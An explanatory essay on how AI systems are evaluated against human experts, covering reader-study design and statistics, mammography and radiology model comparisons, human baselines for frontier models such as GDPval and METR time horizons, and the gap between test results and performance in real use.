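The gap between sessions gives readers time to forget the scans, and a company that wants a shorter gap should have data to support it. Each session contains half the readings from each condition, so if readers are more practised in the second session, both conditions benefit equally. However, readers vary from one session to the next, which makes the result less precise than in a sequential design.

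In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read all the mammograms without AI first and with AI six weeks later. The gap reduces the effect of memory, but because the order was fixed, the effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed between the sessions, such as growing familiarity with the task. For this reason, the FDA recommends randomising the readers, the cases and the conditions.

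The protocol should specify the endpoints, the statistical analysis and what counts as success before the study begins. For each scan, a reader might first decide whether to recall the patient and then rate how suspicious the scan looks from 1 to 100. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give the ROC curve. The two can lead to different conclusions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) collected both from every reader and found a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A company that chose its endpoint after seeing such results could pick the one that improved.

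A reader study needs a control arm, which is usually the same clinicians working without the device. If the device is meant to act as a second reader, the company can instead compare it with double reading by two clinicians. This is a harder test, because a device that improves on one clinician working alone may still add less than a second clinician would.

### Why more readers can't replace more cases

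Each reader in an MRMC study has two AUCs, one for each condition, and the result is the average difference between them. A method that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995, and that later researchers improved, gives the variance of this average for J readers:

variance = (2/J) × [σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 + (J − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

The standard error is its square root. Hillis and Schartz explain the terms:

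| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ²TR | How much the device's true benefit varies between readers (half the variance of that benefit) |
| σ²ε | The variance of the chance error in one reader's AUC in one condition |
| Cov1 | The covariance of one reader's errors in the two conditions |
| Cov2 | The covariance of two readers' errors in the same condition |
| Cov3 | The covariance of two readers' errors in different conditions |

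The chance error, σ²ε, has two sources. A different set of cases would give a different AUC, and a reader may interpret the same image differently on another day. To separate the two, researchers would need readers to repeat the same readings. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) notes that this is uncommon because of the cost.

Covariance measures how strongly two errors tend to go in the same direction. Cov1 has a minus sign because the effect of happening to draw easy or hard scans largely cancels out, as it does when two models answer the same questions.

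The last part, Cov2 − Cov3, is luck that all readers share in one condition but not in the other. If the sample happens to contain many polyps of a kind that the device marks especially well, every reader will benefit more from the device than they would on an average set of scans. Recruiting more readers can't correct this, because they all see the same scans and marks.

Take σ²TR = 0.0004, σ²ε = 0.0010, Cov1 = 0.0005, Cov2 = 0.0004 and Cov3 = 0.0002. With 5 readers:

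variance = (2/5) × [0.0004 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 + 4 × 0.0002] = 0.00068

The standard error is about 0.026. With 15 readers it falls only to 0.022, and with unlimited readers it would still be √(2 × 0.0002), or 0.020. More cases reduce σ²ε and the three covariances in proportion, so doubling the cases halves them. They don't reduce σ²TR, because the true benefit varies between readers however many scans they read. The standard errors are then:

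| Readers | Original number of cases | Twice as many | Four times as many | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0 |

Doubling the cases with 5 readers gives a slightly better result than tripling the readers, and takes a third fewer readings. Adding readers has the same limit when researchers compare a model with a very large number of people. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used assessments from 1,258 trained readers. With that many, there is little uncertainty about how such readers perform on the study's 1,200 mammograms, but the uncertainty from the choice of mammograms remains.

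With σ²TR at 0.0004, the true benefit has a standard deviation of √0.0008, or about 0.028, across readers. If the average benefit were 0.04 and the benefits followed a normal distribution, about 8% of readers would do worse with the device than without it.

A study with very few readers can't estimate the benefit for other readers well, even if it has thousands of cases. In the aorta example, Hillis and Schartz found that a study with 6 readers needed 170 cases and one with 5 needed 213, but one with 3 needed more than 2,000. With 5 readers, 126 cases would be enough for a claim about only those readers, and a claim about radiologists in general requires 87 more.

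### Superiority and non-inferiority

A study of whether a device helps clinicians normally aims to show superiority, meaning that the whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero. Someone who wants to replace a clinician with a model may only need a non-inferiority study, which tests whether the model is not much worse. The researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest loss they will accept, and the model passes if the interval excludes any loss as large as the margin.

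The table below shows four possible results for the model's sensitivity minus the clinicians', in percentage points:

| Difference, with 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior with a margin of 5? | Non-inferior with a margin of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (+1 to +7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −2 (−3 to −1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2 (−6 to +2) | No | No | Yes |
| +1 (−8 to +10) | No | No | Yes |

The model in the second row is almost certainly worse than the clinicians but still passes. The fourth model did slightly better than the clinicians in the sample but fails at the smaller margin because the study was too small.

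Whether a margin is reasonable depends on the measure. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a British study of breast screening, used a margin of 5 percentage points and gave a fall in specificity from 92% to 87% as an example. That fall would raise false alarms from 8% to 13% of healthy women, an increase of more than 60%.

A company also has a financial reason to prefer a wide margin, because a narrower one requires a larger study. Under Hillis and Schartz's method, showing that two equally good tests differ by less than 0.05 in AUC takes about as many readers and cases as detecting an improvement of 0.05. Researchers should therefore justify the margin by how much harm a difference that large could cause.

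### Mammography models against radiologists

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues (2020) tested a Google model that predicts breast cancer from screening mammograms. According to HealthExec, a separate research organisation had six qualified US radiologists grade 500 mammograms that McKinney's team had selected at random from its American data. The model did better than all six, with an AUC 0.115 higher than the average radiologist's.

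That is a large difference, and the outside organisation makes it more credible. But six radiologists are a small sample of the profession, and the rating scale may have lowered their AUC. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Coarse categories can lower a reader's AUC if researchers calculate it directly from the scores. For example, a radiologist who gives only yes-or-no answers, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, gets an AUC of 0.85, but might get about 0.93 on a fine scale. The effect would have been smaller here because BI-RADS has more than two categories, but it wouldn't lower the AUC of a model whose scores can take any value.

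McKinney and colleagues also compared the model with decisions that radiologists had made in routine screening. The model reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4 points in the United States, but by only 1.2 and 2.7 points in Britain. A model's advantage over radiologists thus depends a good deal on which radiologists it is compared with.

A model that outperforms radiologists on average can still miss cancers they catch. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI* describes a cancerous dense mass that all six radiologists found and the model missed.

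A much larger British study of a later version appeared in March 2026. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's model on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. Some of the researchers work for Google. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and in many cases a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. The main comparison was with the first reader, using a margin of 5 percentage points:

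| Measure | Model | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look poor because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later. Some of these may not have been visible on the first mammogram. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%.

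The model was superior to the first reader on sensitivity and non-inferior on specificity. Non-inferior here means slightly but clearly worse, as in the second row of the earlier table, because a drop of 0.9 points among 113,972 women without cancer is far too large to be chance. The model flagged about 208 more cancers than the first reader and raised about 1,000 more false alarms. The 5-point margin allowed well over 5,000 more false alarms than the first reader raised, and the model would have failed the non-inferiority test if the margin had been half a point.

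Some of the gain in sensitivity could come from flagging more women. If the readers' level of suspicion follows the usual bell-shaped curves, a first reader who lowered her threshold until her specificity matched the model's would reach a sensitivity of about 47%. The lower threshold would then explain only about 3 points of the 10-point gain.

The study also shows that a model can fail a non-inferiority test in a subgroup where it appears to do better. Among women from the most deprived areas, the model's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's, but the group had so few cancers that the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

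A case can count as correct even if the model marked the wrong place. The model flagged 25.0% of the women whose cancer appeared between screening rounds. Among those it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases and the precise lesion in 58.1%. A radiologist who checks a mark in the wrong place could easily dismiss a flag that was counted as correct.

In a 2020 simulation, McKinney and colleagues estimated that using the model in double reading would cut the second reader's workload by 88% with non-inferior performance. A fuller simulation in the 2026 study found that replacing the second reader with the model cut human readings before arbitration by 46% but increased arbitration readings by 60%, for a total saving of 32% in reading time. The simulated pair of one human and the model found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found. However,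 the historical readers never saw the model's output, so the simulation can't show how often an arbitration panel would have believed it.

Even the specificity comparison didn't carry over directly to later patients. When Kelly and colleagues ran the model silently at 12 sites in 2023, it initially flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, whereas the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The mammograms had changed since 2016, and the team had to raise the threshold, although the AUC was as high as before.

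### A model sits a radiology examination

British radiologists have to pass an examination in which they must interpret at least 27 of 30 X-rays correctly in 35 minutes. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues gave ten mock versions, 300 X-rays in all, to a commercial model called Smarturgences and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real examination within the previous year.

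The model's developer had designed it for chest, bone and joint X-rays but not for the skull, spine or abdomen. It gave no result for 41 of the 300 images, so its accuracy depended on how the researchers scored these:

| Treatment of the 41 images | Model's accuracy | Mock examinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 79.5% | 2 of 10 |
| Count them as "normal" | 77.3% | 1 of 10 |
| Count them as "abnormal", with the right diagnosis where there was one | 73.7% | 0 of 10 |
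| Count them as wrong | 68.7% | 0 of 10 |

The average radiologist scored 84.8% on the images that the model could read and 85.2% on all of them. Leaving out the 41 images that the model could not read evaluates it for its intended use and is fairer to the product. But a claim that the model could do the job of a radiologist, who has to read every image, requires counting those 41 as wrong.

On the images it could read, the model had almost the same sensitivity as the radiologists (83.6% against 84.1%) but much lower specificity (75.2% against 87.3%). For this comparison, the researchers counted all its findings as positive, including those it labelled uncertain. When they counted only the certain ones, specificity rose to 90.4% and sensitivity fell to 66.7%, while accuracy hardly changed. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that the model matches radiologists on sensitivity or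 that it beats them on specificity, but not both at the same threshold.

The number of examinations passed is a poor measure of ability. A reader with a true accuracy of 85% would pass a 30-image examination about 32% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 80% would pass about 12% of the time. The average radiologist passed four of the ten examinations and the model passed two, so a modest difference in accuracy looks like a twofold difference in skill. Ten examinations are also too few to measure pass rates well.

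The model and the radiologists tended to make different mistakes on at least some images. More than half of the radiologists were wrong on 20 X-rays, and the model was right on 10 of these. More than 90% of the radiologists were right on another 148, and the model was wrong on 14 of those. A team that knew when to trust the model and when to trust the radiologists could do better than either. But Shelmerdine and colleagues didn't show the radiologists the model's answers, so we don't know whether radiologists would accept the 10 correct answers and reject the 14 wrong ones. The radiologists had expected the model to do almost as well as they did, and to beat them in three of the ten examinations, so some might have trusted it too much.

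### How a study changes the readers

The FDA warns that clinicians may read differently in a reader study because they know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. They might concentrate less, or flag doubtful findings more freely because nobody will have an unnecessary biopsy. The 26 radiologists in the examination study worked at home, without supervision or any risk of failing, and Shelmerdine and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their low scores. But they had all recently prepared for the same examination, so they may have been better at it than most radiologists.

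Context bias from an enriched test set can also make a comparison misleading. Suppose a radiologist has 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity in ordinary screening. In a study where half the cases are cancers, she calls cases abnormal more readily, so her specificity falls to 85% and her sensitivity rises to about 93%. A model with 95% specificity and 85% sensitivity would beat her in ordinary screening, but in the study she finds more cancers than the model does. Her AUC may not change, which is one reason to include it.

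Reader studies differ in how they handle test sets enriched with abnormal cases. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, ten radiologists examined images of 1,024 breasts, 73 of which had cancer. The researchers told them that the set contained extra cancers but not how many. In the mock radiology examinations, about half of the X-rays were abnormal, as candidates for the real examination know to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a set with equal numbers of women with and without cancer. They also had the original assessments from routine screening, so they could compare how radiologists assessed the same mammograms in routine practice and in an enriched set.

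The artificial conditions of a reader study distort a comparison between a model and clinicians more than a comparison of clinicians with and without a device. In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, the same readers work under the same conditions with and without the device, so much of the distortion cancels out. It doesn't cancel when clinicians are compared with a model, because the conditions affect the clinicians but not the model's output. Some distortion remains even in an MRMC study, since readers with no patient at risk may be more willing to follow the device's marks than they would be at work.

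Studies often withhold information as well. In the examination study, neither the radiologists nor the model had information about why the patient had come to hospital. This is realistic for that examination but not for a ward, where radiologists can use a note such as "pain after a fall, left wrist" to decide where to look. The ultrasound study gave its radiologists the patient's age and the technician's notes, while the model received only images. This is closer to practice, where radiologists would have the same advantage.

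Earlier images may matter even more. In the British mammography study, the first human reader flagged 11.8% of women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammogram, and the model flagged 7.1%. For women who had attended before, the study's totals imply about 4.5% for the human reader and 6.4% for the model. Women at their first screening also differ in other ways, such as being younger. But the model read the same mammograms and its rate changed little, so those differences probably don't explain most of the drop in the human reader's rate. The rate may have dropped because human readers could see whether a suspicious shadow had been there three years earlier. A laboratory study that left out the earlier mammograms would remove this advantage and could make the model look better than radiologists at avoiding false alarms, when radiologists were better at this for most women in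 screening.

Kelly and colleagues avoided these problems by using decisions that radiologists had made about real patients, with whatever information they had at the time. Because those radiologists worked without the model, their decisions can't show what clinicians would do with its output. Researchers have to learn that from MRMC studies and, eventually, from trials in live screening.

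## Human baselines for frontier models

Developers of frontier models often claim that a model is "better than experts". The evidence is usually a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A reader study in radiology can take its readers, cases and working conditions from an existing job. But a general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as answering virology questions and drafting contracts, so its evaluators have to decide which people to compare it with and how those people should work, and each decision can change the result.

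### What "better than experts" has to specify

Suppose a model scores 65% on a set of biology questions and "experts" score 50%. The lead would mean little if the experts were students, had two minutes per question or couldn't look anything up. It could also arise because the experts answered only the hardest questions, or because the graders could tell which answers came from the model.

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

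McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite that review for several specific failings. Samples of people are often small, some claims of scoring "above human average" don't define how expert the humans were, and evaluators sometimes shorten the test for people to save money. STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks for these details about the human side of a comparison:

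| Choice | What the report should give | How the choice can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number, qualifications and recruitment | Fifteen people from one laboratory may all lack the same knowledge |
| Questions | Any difference between the human test and the model's | People may have answered an easier or harder subset |
| Time and tools | The time allowed, the time people typically spent and the resources they could use | People do worse without tools they use every day |
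| Motivation | Pay or other incentives, and any signs of low effort | People on a flat fee may guess and move on |
| Grading | Who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed | Graders may reward a familiar style |
| Scores | A summary such as the average, with its uncertainty | A small lead may be due to chance |

An invented example in STREAM shows how uncertain a baseline can be. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 65% would beat this average, but another sample of equally qualified experts could easily average more than 65%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 60 experts, assuming that most of the uncertainty comes from differences between them.

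A developer advertising a model benefits if the humans in the baseline do badly, because the model then seems impressive, but a developer trying to show that its model is too weak to help someone make a weapon benefits if they do well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated or badly equipped participants can make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

### Professionals who judge finished work

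In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on paid work, professionals directly compare a lawyer's memo with a model's, because an answer key can't settle which is better.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They selected occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. A language model classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, were digital. The results therefore apply to these mainly digital occupations, not to the whole economy. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220, five per occupation.

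The experts who provided the human baseline were better qualified than typical professionals. They had at least 4 years of experience and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request and the work an expert produced in response. The experts based the tasks on their own jobs, so they presumably knew the background well.

Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the unlabelled work of the human and the model. Each model produced three versions per task, and three graders judged each version. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. These scores date from autumn 2025, so they are an outdated guide to current models.

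The 95% margin of error on the 47.6% figure is between about 2 and 7 points, depending on how often the nine comparisons for a task agree. Even the wider margin doesn't account for differences between professionals, because each task has only one piece of human work. If OpenAI had asked a different accountant to prepare the same spreadsheet, the model might have won where it lost.

Human graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement between human graders was 71%. Two graders who chose between win and loss by coin toss would average 50%, so agreement corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, is only about 0.42. OpenAI's automated grader averaged 66% agreement with human graders, and agreed with them less on work by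 strong OpenAI models.

Grading errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If each comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would mean each grader was wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was really better on 30% of tasks would then appear to win 37%. The effect is small for a model with a win rate near 50%. Some comparisons may also have no right answer, because graders may disagree as a matter of taste. The blinding was imperfect too, because graders could sometimes recognise a model from its style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

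A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GDPval's instructions are also more complete than those employers usually give. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

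GDPval's comparison of speed depends heavily on the human figures. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, whose tasks took 404 minutes on average. But someone has to check the output, which took 109 minutes, and redo the task if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is:

model time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × human time

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

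The gain is then a factor of 1.12 rather than 90. The experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked them, but nobody measured them. If the true average were 323 minutes, a fifth less than reported, the gain would fall to 1.04.

### Timing people on long tasks

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures these human times directly where it can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. The professionals worked on most of the tasks in the same computer environment as the models, while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

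METR estimates how long a task takes people by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task. If two more people give up after 10 hours, the estimate stays at 4 hours, although their failures suggest that the task is harder. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping failures makes tasks seem shorter and so understates the models' abilities. The bias is worst for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

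Many of the human failures had little to do with task difficulty. The bonuses encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task that they expected to pay better. Although METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which they regard as artificially low.

The choice of people has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer; one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The range is rough because only four issues allowed the comparison, but the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better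 than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore likens a time horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time, rather than someone who already knows the project.

An error in the human times doesn't always distort the trend. METR fits this curve for each model, where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability:

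probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

If every human completion time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is also twice what it should be. The newest model's 12-hour horizon should then be 6 hours, but the number of months horizons take to double is unchanged. If only the times for long tasks are wrong, the error affects the newest models most and distorts the trend.

METR has the fewest measured human completion times for tasks of eight hours or more. In the original study, 148 of 169 tasks had measured times. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured times fell from 6 to 5, and the other 26 had estimates. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the published figure for tasks in METR's main collection that nobody completed is a forecast by the person who created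 the task.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while holding the human times fixed, so the intervals leave out errors in the human times. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Allowing for errors in the human times would probably widen that interval.

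In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The original study had only about three or four successful attempts per measured task, apart from the very short tasks that METR's own staff timed. If people's times on a task typically vary by a factor of two either way, the geometric mean of four attempts is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. These errors partly cancel over many tasks, but errors that affect every task, such as those from hiring people who don't know the code, do not. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against a claim such as "the model can do 12 hours of work" than against the finding that time horizons have grown quickly.

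METR published a new set of tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Longer tasks give stronger models more chances to fail, which METR needs to locate the models' limits, but these tasks are also the hardest to time.

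### Doctors without their usual tools

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, reported a much larger gap between people and models. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. A doctor or model starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. One language model supplies the findings and another grades the diagnosis. Microsoft's orchestrator has a model play five medical roles that debate what to do next. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, while the doctors averaged 19.9%.

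The 21 doctors were generalists in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information, because the cases are published online and a search could have revealed the answers. But doctors at work look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. The researchers could have let the doctors look things up without exposing the answers by providing an offline textbook library or using unpublished cases. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have made them rush. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

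The study therefore supports the claim that, on unusually hard cases, the system outperforms generalists who work alone and from memory. The doctors would probably have scored higher with their usual tools, but their scores would have had to quadruple to match the system's. The results don't show whether the system would help with ordinary patients. Every patient in the set had a serious or instructive condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

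The best doctor scored 41%, about twice the average, but some of that lead is probably luck. The doctors completed about 36 cases each, and if all 21 had a true accuracy of 20%, the highest score would still be about 33% on average. When a developer claims to beat "the best expert", picking the top scorer inflates the human score, just as picking the best of many model versions inflates the model's. A fairer test would identify the best doctor on one set of cases and compare that doctor with the model on another.

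Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. The choice can determine whether the model comes out ahead. Suppose three doctors solve 20, 30 and 40 of the same 100 cases, an average of 30. If they all solve different cases, at least one of them has the right diagnosis in 90, but if they mostly solve the same ones, the figure could be as low as 40. A model that solves 60 beats both the average and the best doctor but might lose to the team. Researchers would have to test a real team, because its score depends on how much the doctors' knowledge overlaps and whether they can recognise which of them is right.

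The right human baseline depends on what the model would replace. A village clinic with one doctor and no specialist nearby could reasonably compare the model with that doctor, but a teaching hospital needs to compare the model with its whole referral system.

### Experts who answer different questions

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, knowledge that could be misused. Virology is too broad for one person to know all of it, so each virologist received questions that matched their own field. This makes the comparison demanding, because a model that wins has outperformed specialists on their own subjects.

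The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in a 279-question virology test. The report correctly compares the model with experts on the same subset, but the result doesn't apply to the virology questions that need images. The low expert score is also a reason to check the answer key. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but experts also wrote FrontierMath, and it still had errors.

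When specialists answer only questions in their own field, testers can't separate differences in ability from differences in question difficulty. Suppose an influenza specialist answers 4 of 10 influenza questions correctly and a herpes specialist answers 2 of 10 herpes questions correctly. The influenza specialist may be more capable, or the herpes questions may be harder. Testers can still compare a model with these particular specialists, but they can't estimate how much the result would change with other specialists.

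A simple average of all human answers can give some topics more weight in the human score than in the model's. If 18 of 20 specialists study influenza, 90% of the human answers are about influenza, while the model answers every question once. Testers can avoid this by averaging the human scores for each question first, then averaging across questions.

A fully crossed MRMC study lets researchers separate differences between readers from differences between cases. The four evaluations depart from this design to different degrees:

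| Study | Who supplies the human result for one item | Can researchers separate people from items? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed MRMC study | Every reader | Yes |
| Nori and colleagues | About 14 of the 21 doctors, on average | Largely, because the doctors' cases overlap |
| Kwa and colleagues | A few contractors, or an estimate | Only where the same people attempted several of the same tasks |
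| Patwardhan and colleagues | One professional | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Specialists in the question's field | Only among specialists who share questions |

For GDPval, evaluators could ask three accountants to do each accounting task. Having every participant do every task would make little sense, because nurses would have to do accountants' work. In virology, evaluators could give every participant the same ten questions in addition to questions from their own field. They could then fit a mixed model, like the one NIST recommends for comparing language models, and use the overlap between participants to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty.

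### Whether a strict baseline is worth the cost

Good baselines are expensive. Grading each model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of professional time, or roughly a year's full-time work, if graders judge every comparison separately at over an hour each. Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If half of all attempts at a 40-hour task fail, getting four successes could take 320 hours of paid work for a single data point. Suitable experts may also be scarce, and the law may restrict who can see questions about weapons.

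Models can also become too capable for a human baseline to be useful while evaluators are still collecting it. METR had already reached this point with time horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A more precise human average is of little use if a model already scores far above every expert.

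These objections are strongest against the requirement for large samples. When a model scores 80% and experts score 20%, the model would still be well ahead if the human score were off by 15 points, so a small sample may be enough. Precision matters when the scores are close. But a larger sample can't correct for unfair conditions. Testing 200 doctors without their textbooks would give a precise score, but it wouldn't show how well they do with them.

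Much of what Wei and colleagues and STREAM ask for also takes little work to provide. A developer that has already run a baseline knows how many people took part, what it paid them and which tools they could use, and can report this in a paragraph. Evaluators can reduce the cost of testing by giving people a random sample of the questions and comparing their results with the model's on the same sample. This widens the interval but doesn't bias the comparison towards the people or the model.

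Evaluators can sometimes use an existing record of human work. METR did this for its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had made 82 documented improvements. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked a model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The interviews were essential because most of the contributors' time had gone into failed ideas, which the list of improvements did not include.

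If a human baseline isn't feasible or informative, STREAM asks the developer to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. A panel of experts could decide in advance which scores would be worrying, or the developer of a less capable model could show that the model scores below a leading one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each developer shows only that its model is no more dangerous than the current leader, the acceptable level of danger rises whenever the leader improves.

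### Claims that need no human comparison

A claim about an absolute error rate doesn't need a human baseline. To support a claim that its model issues fewer than 1% of refunds wrongly, a company needs a large enough representative sample of refund requests, with correct answers. How often human staff make mistakes doesn't affect whether the claim is true. The same applies to a claim that a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, or that a new version makes half as many errors as the old one.

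The human error rate matters again when the company decides whether 1% is good enough. If its staff wrongly issue 3% of refunds, the model would reduce mistakes, provided it handles the same mix of requests and its mistakes cost no more. If they wrongly issue 0.2%, the model would make up to five times as many, even though the claim of "under 1%" is true.

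## From test results to performance in use

Suppose the company with the refund model tests it on a large random sample of past requests and finds that it gets fewer than 1% wrong. Once staff start using the model, some type a short summary of the complaint instead of pasting in the customer's email, and some approve whatever the model suggests. Customers gradually learn which phrases get their money back. Mistakes could become several times as common, even though the test was sound.

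In most tests, the model gets prepared inputs and testers score its output, but in use, people decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. Suppose a medical chatbot includes the right condition in its suggestions 95% of the time when it gets a full description and 50% of the time when it gets a partial one. If 40% of users describe their symptoms fully, it suggests the right condition to 68% of users (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50%). If two-thirds of those users then pick it from the suggestions, about 45% of all users end up with the right answer.

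Users can also follow a model when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who work with AI. Readers of scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and bad advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. These studies were small or simulated, so they are better evidence that automation bias occurs than of how much harm it does in practice.

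### Silent running and randomised trials

The easiest step beyond a test on stored cases is to run the model silently, making predictions on data as they arrive without anyone acting on them, as Youssef and colleagues recommend for hospitals. A sepsis model may do well on stored records that include a blood result, but on a ward it may have to make its prediction before the laboratory has sent that result. Silent running also reveals what has changed since the stored cases were collected. Kelly and colleagues used it to discover, before Google's mammography model could affect any patient, that the model needed a higher threshold.

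Silent running can't show how people respond to the output. It also works poorly for agents. A travel-booking agent, for example, can run silently only until its first booking, because the airline won't reply to a booking the agent didn't make.

If no clinician reviews a system's output before it is acted on, a prospective accuracy study measures much more of what matters in use. Sánchez describes such a study of an autonomous system that looks for diabetic eye disease. In 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care.

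Researchers can also let the output affect care without randomising anyone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than the usual double reading. Each woman serves as her own control in this design, which makes the comparison precise. But an extra reader can only send more mammograms to the meeting, so the design is better suited to claims about adding AI to two radiologists than to claims about replacing one of them.

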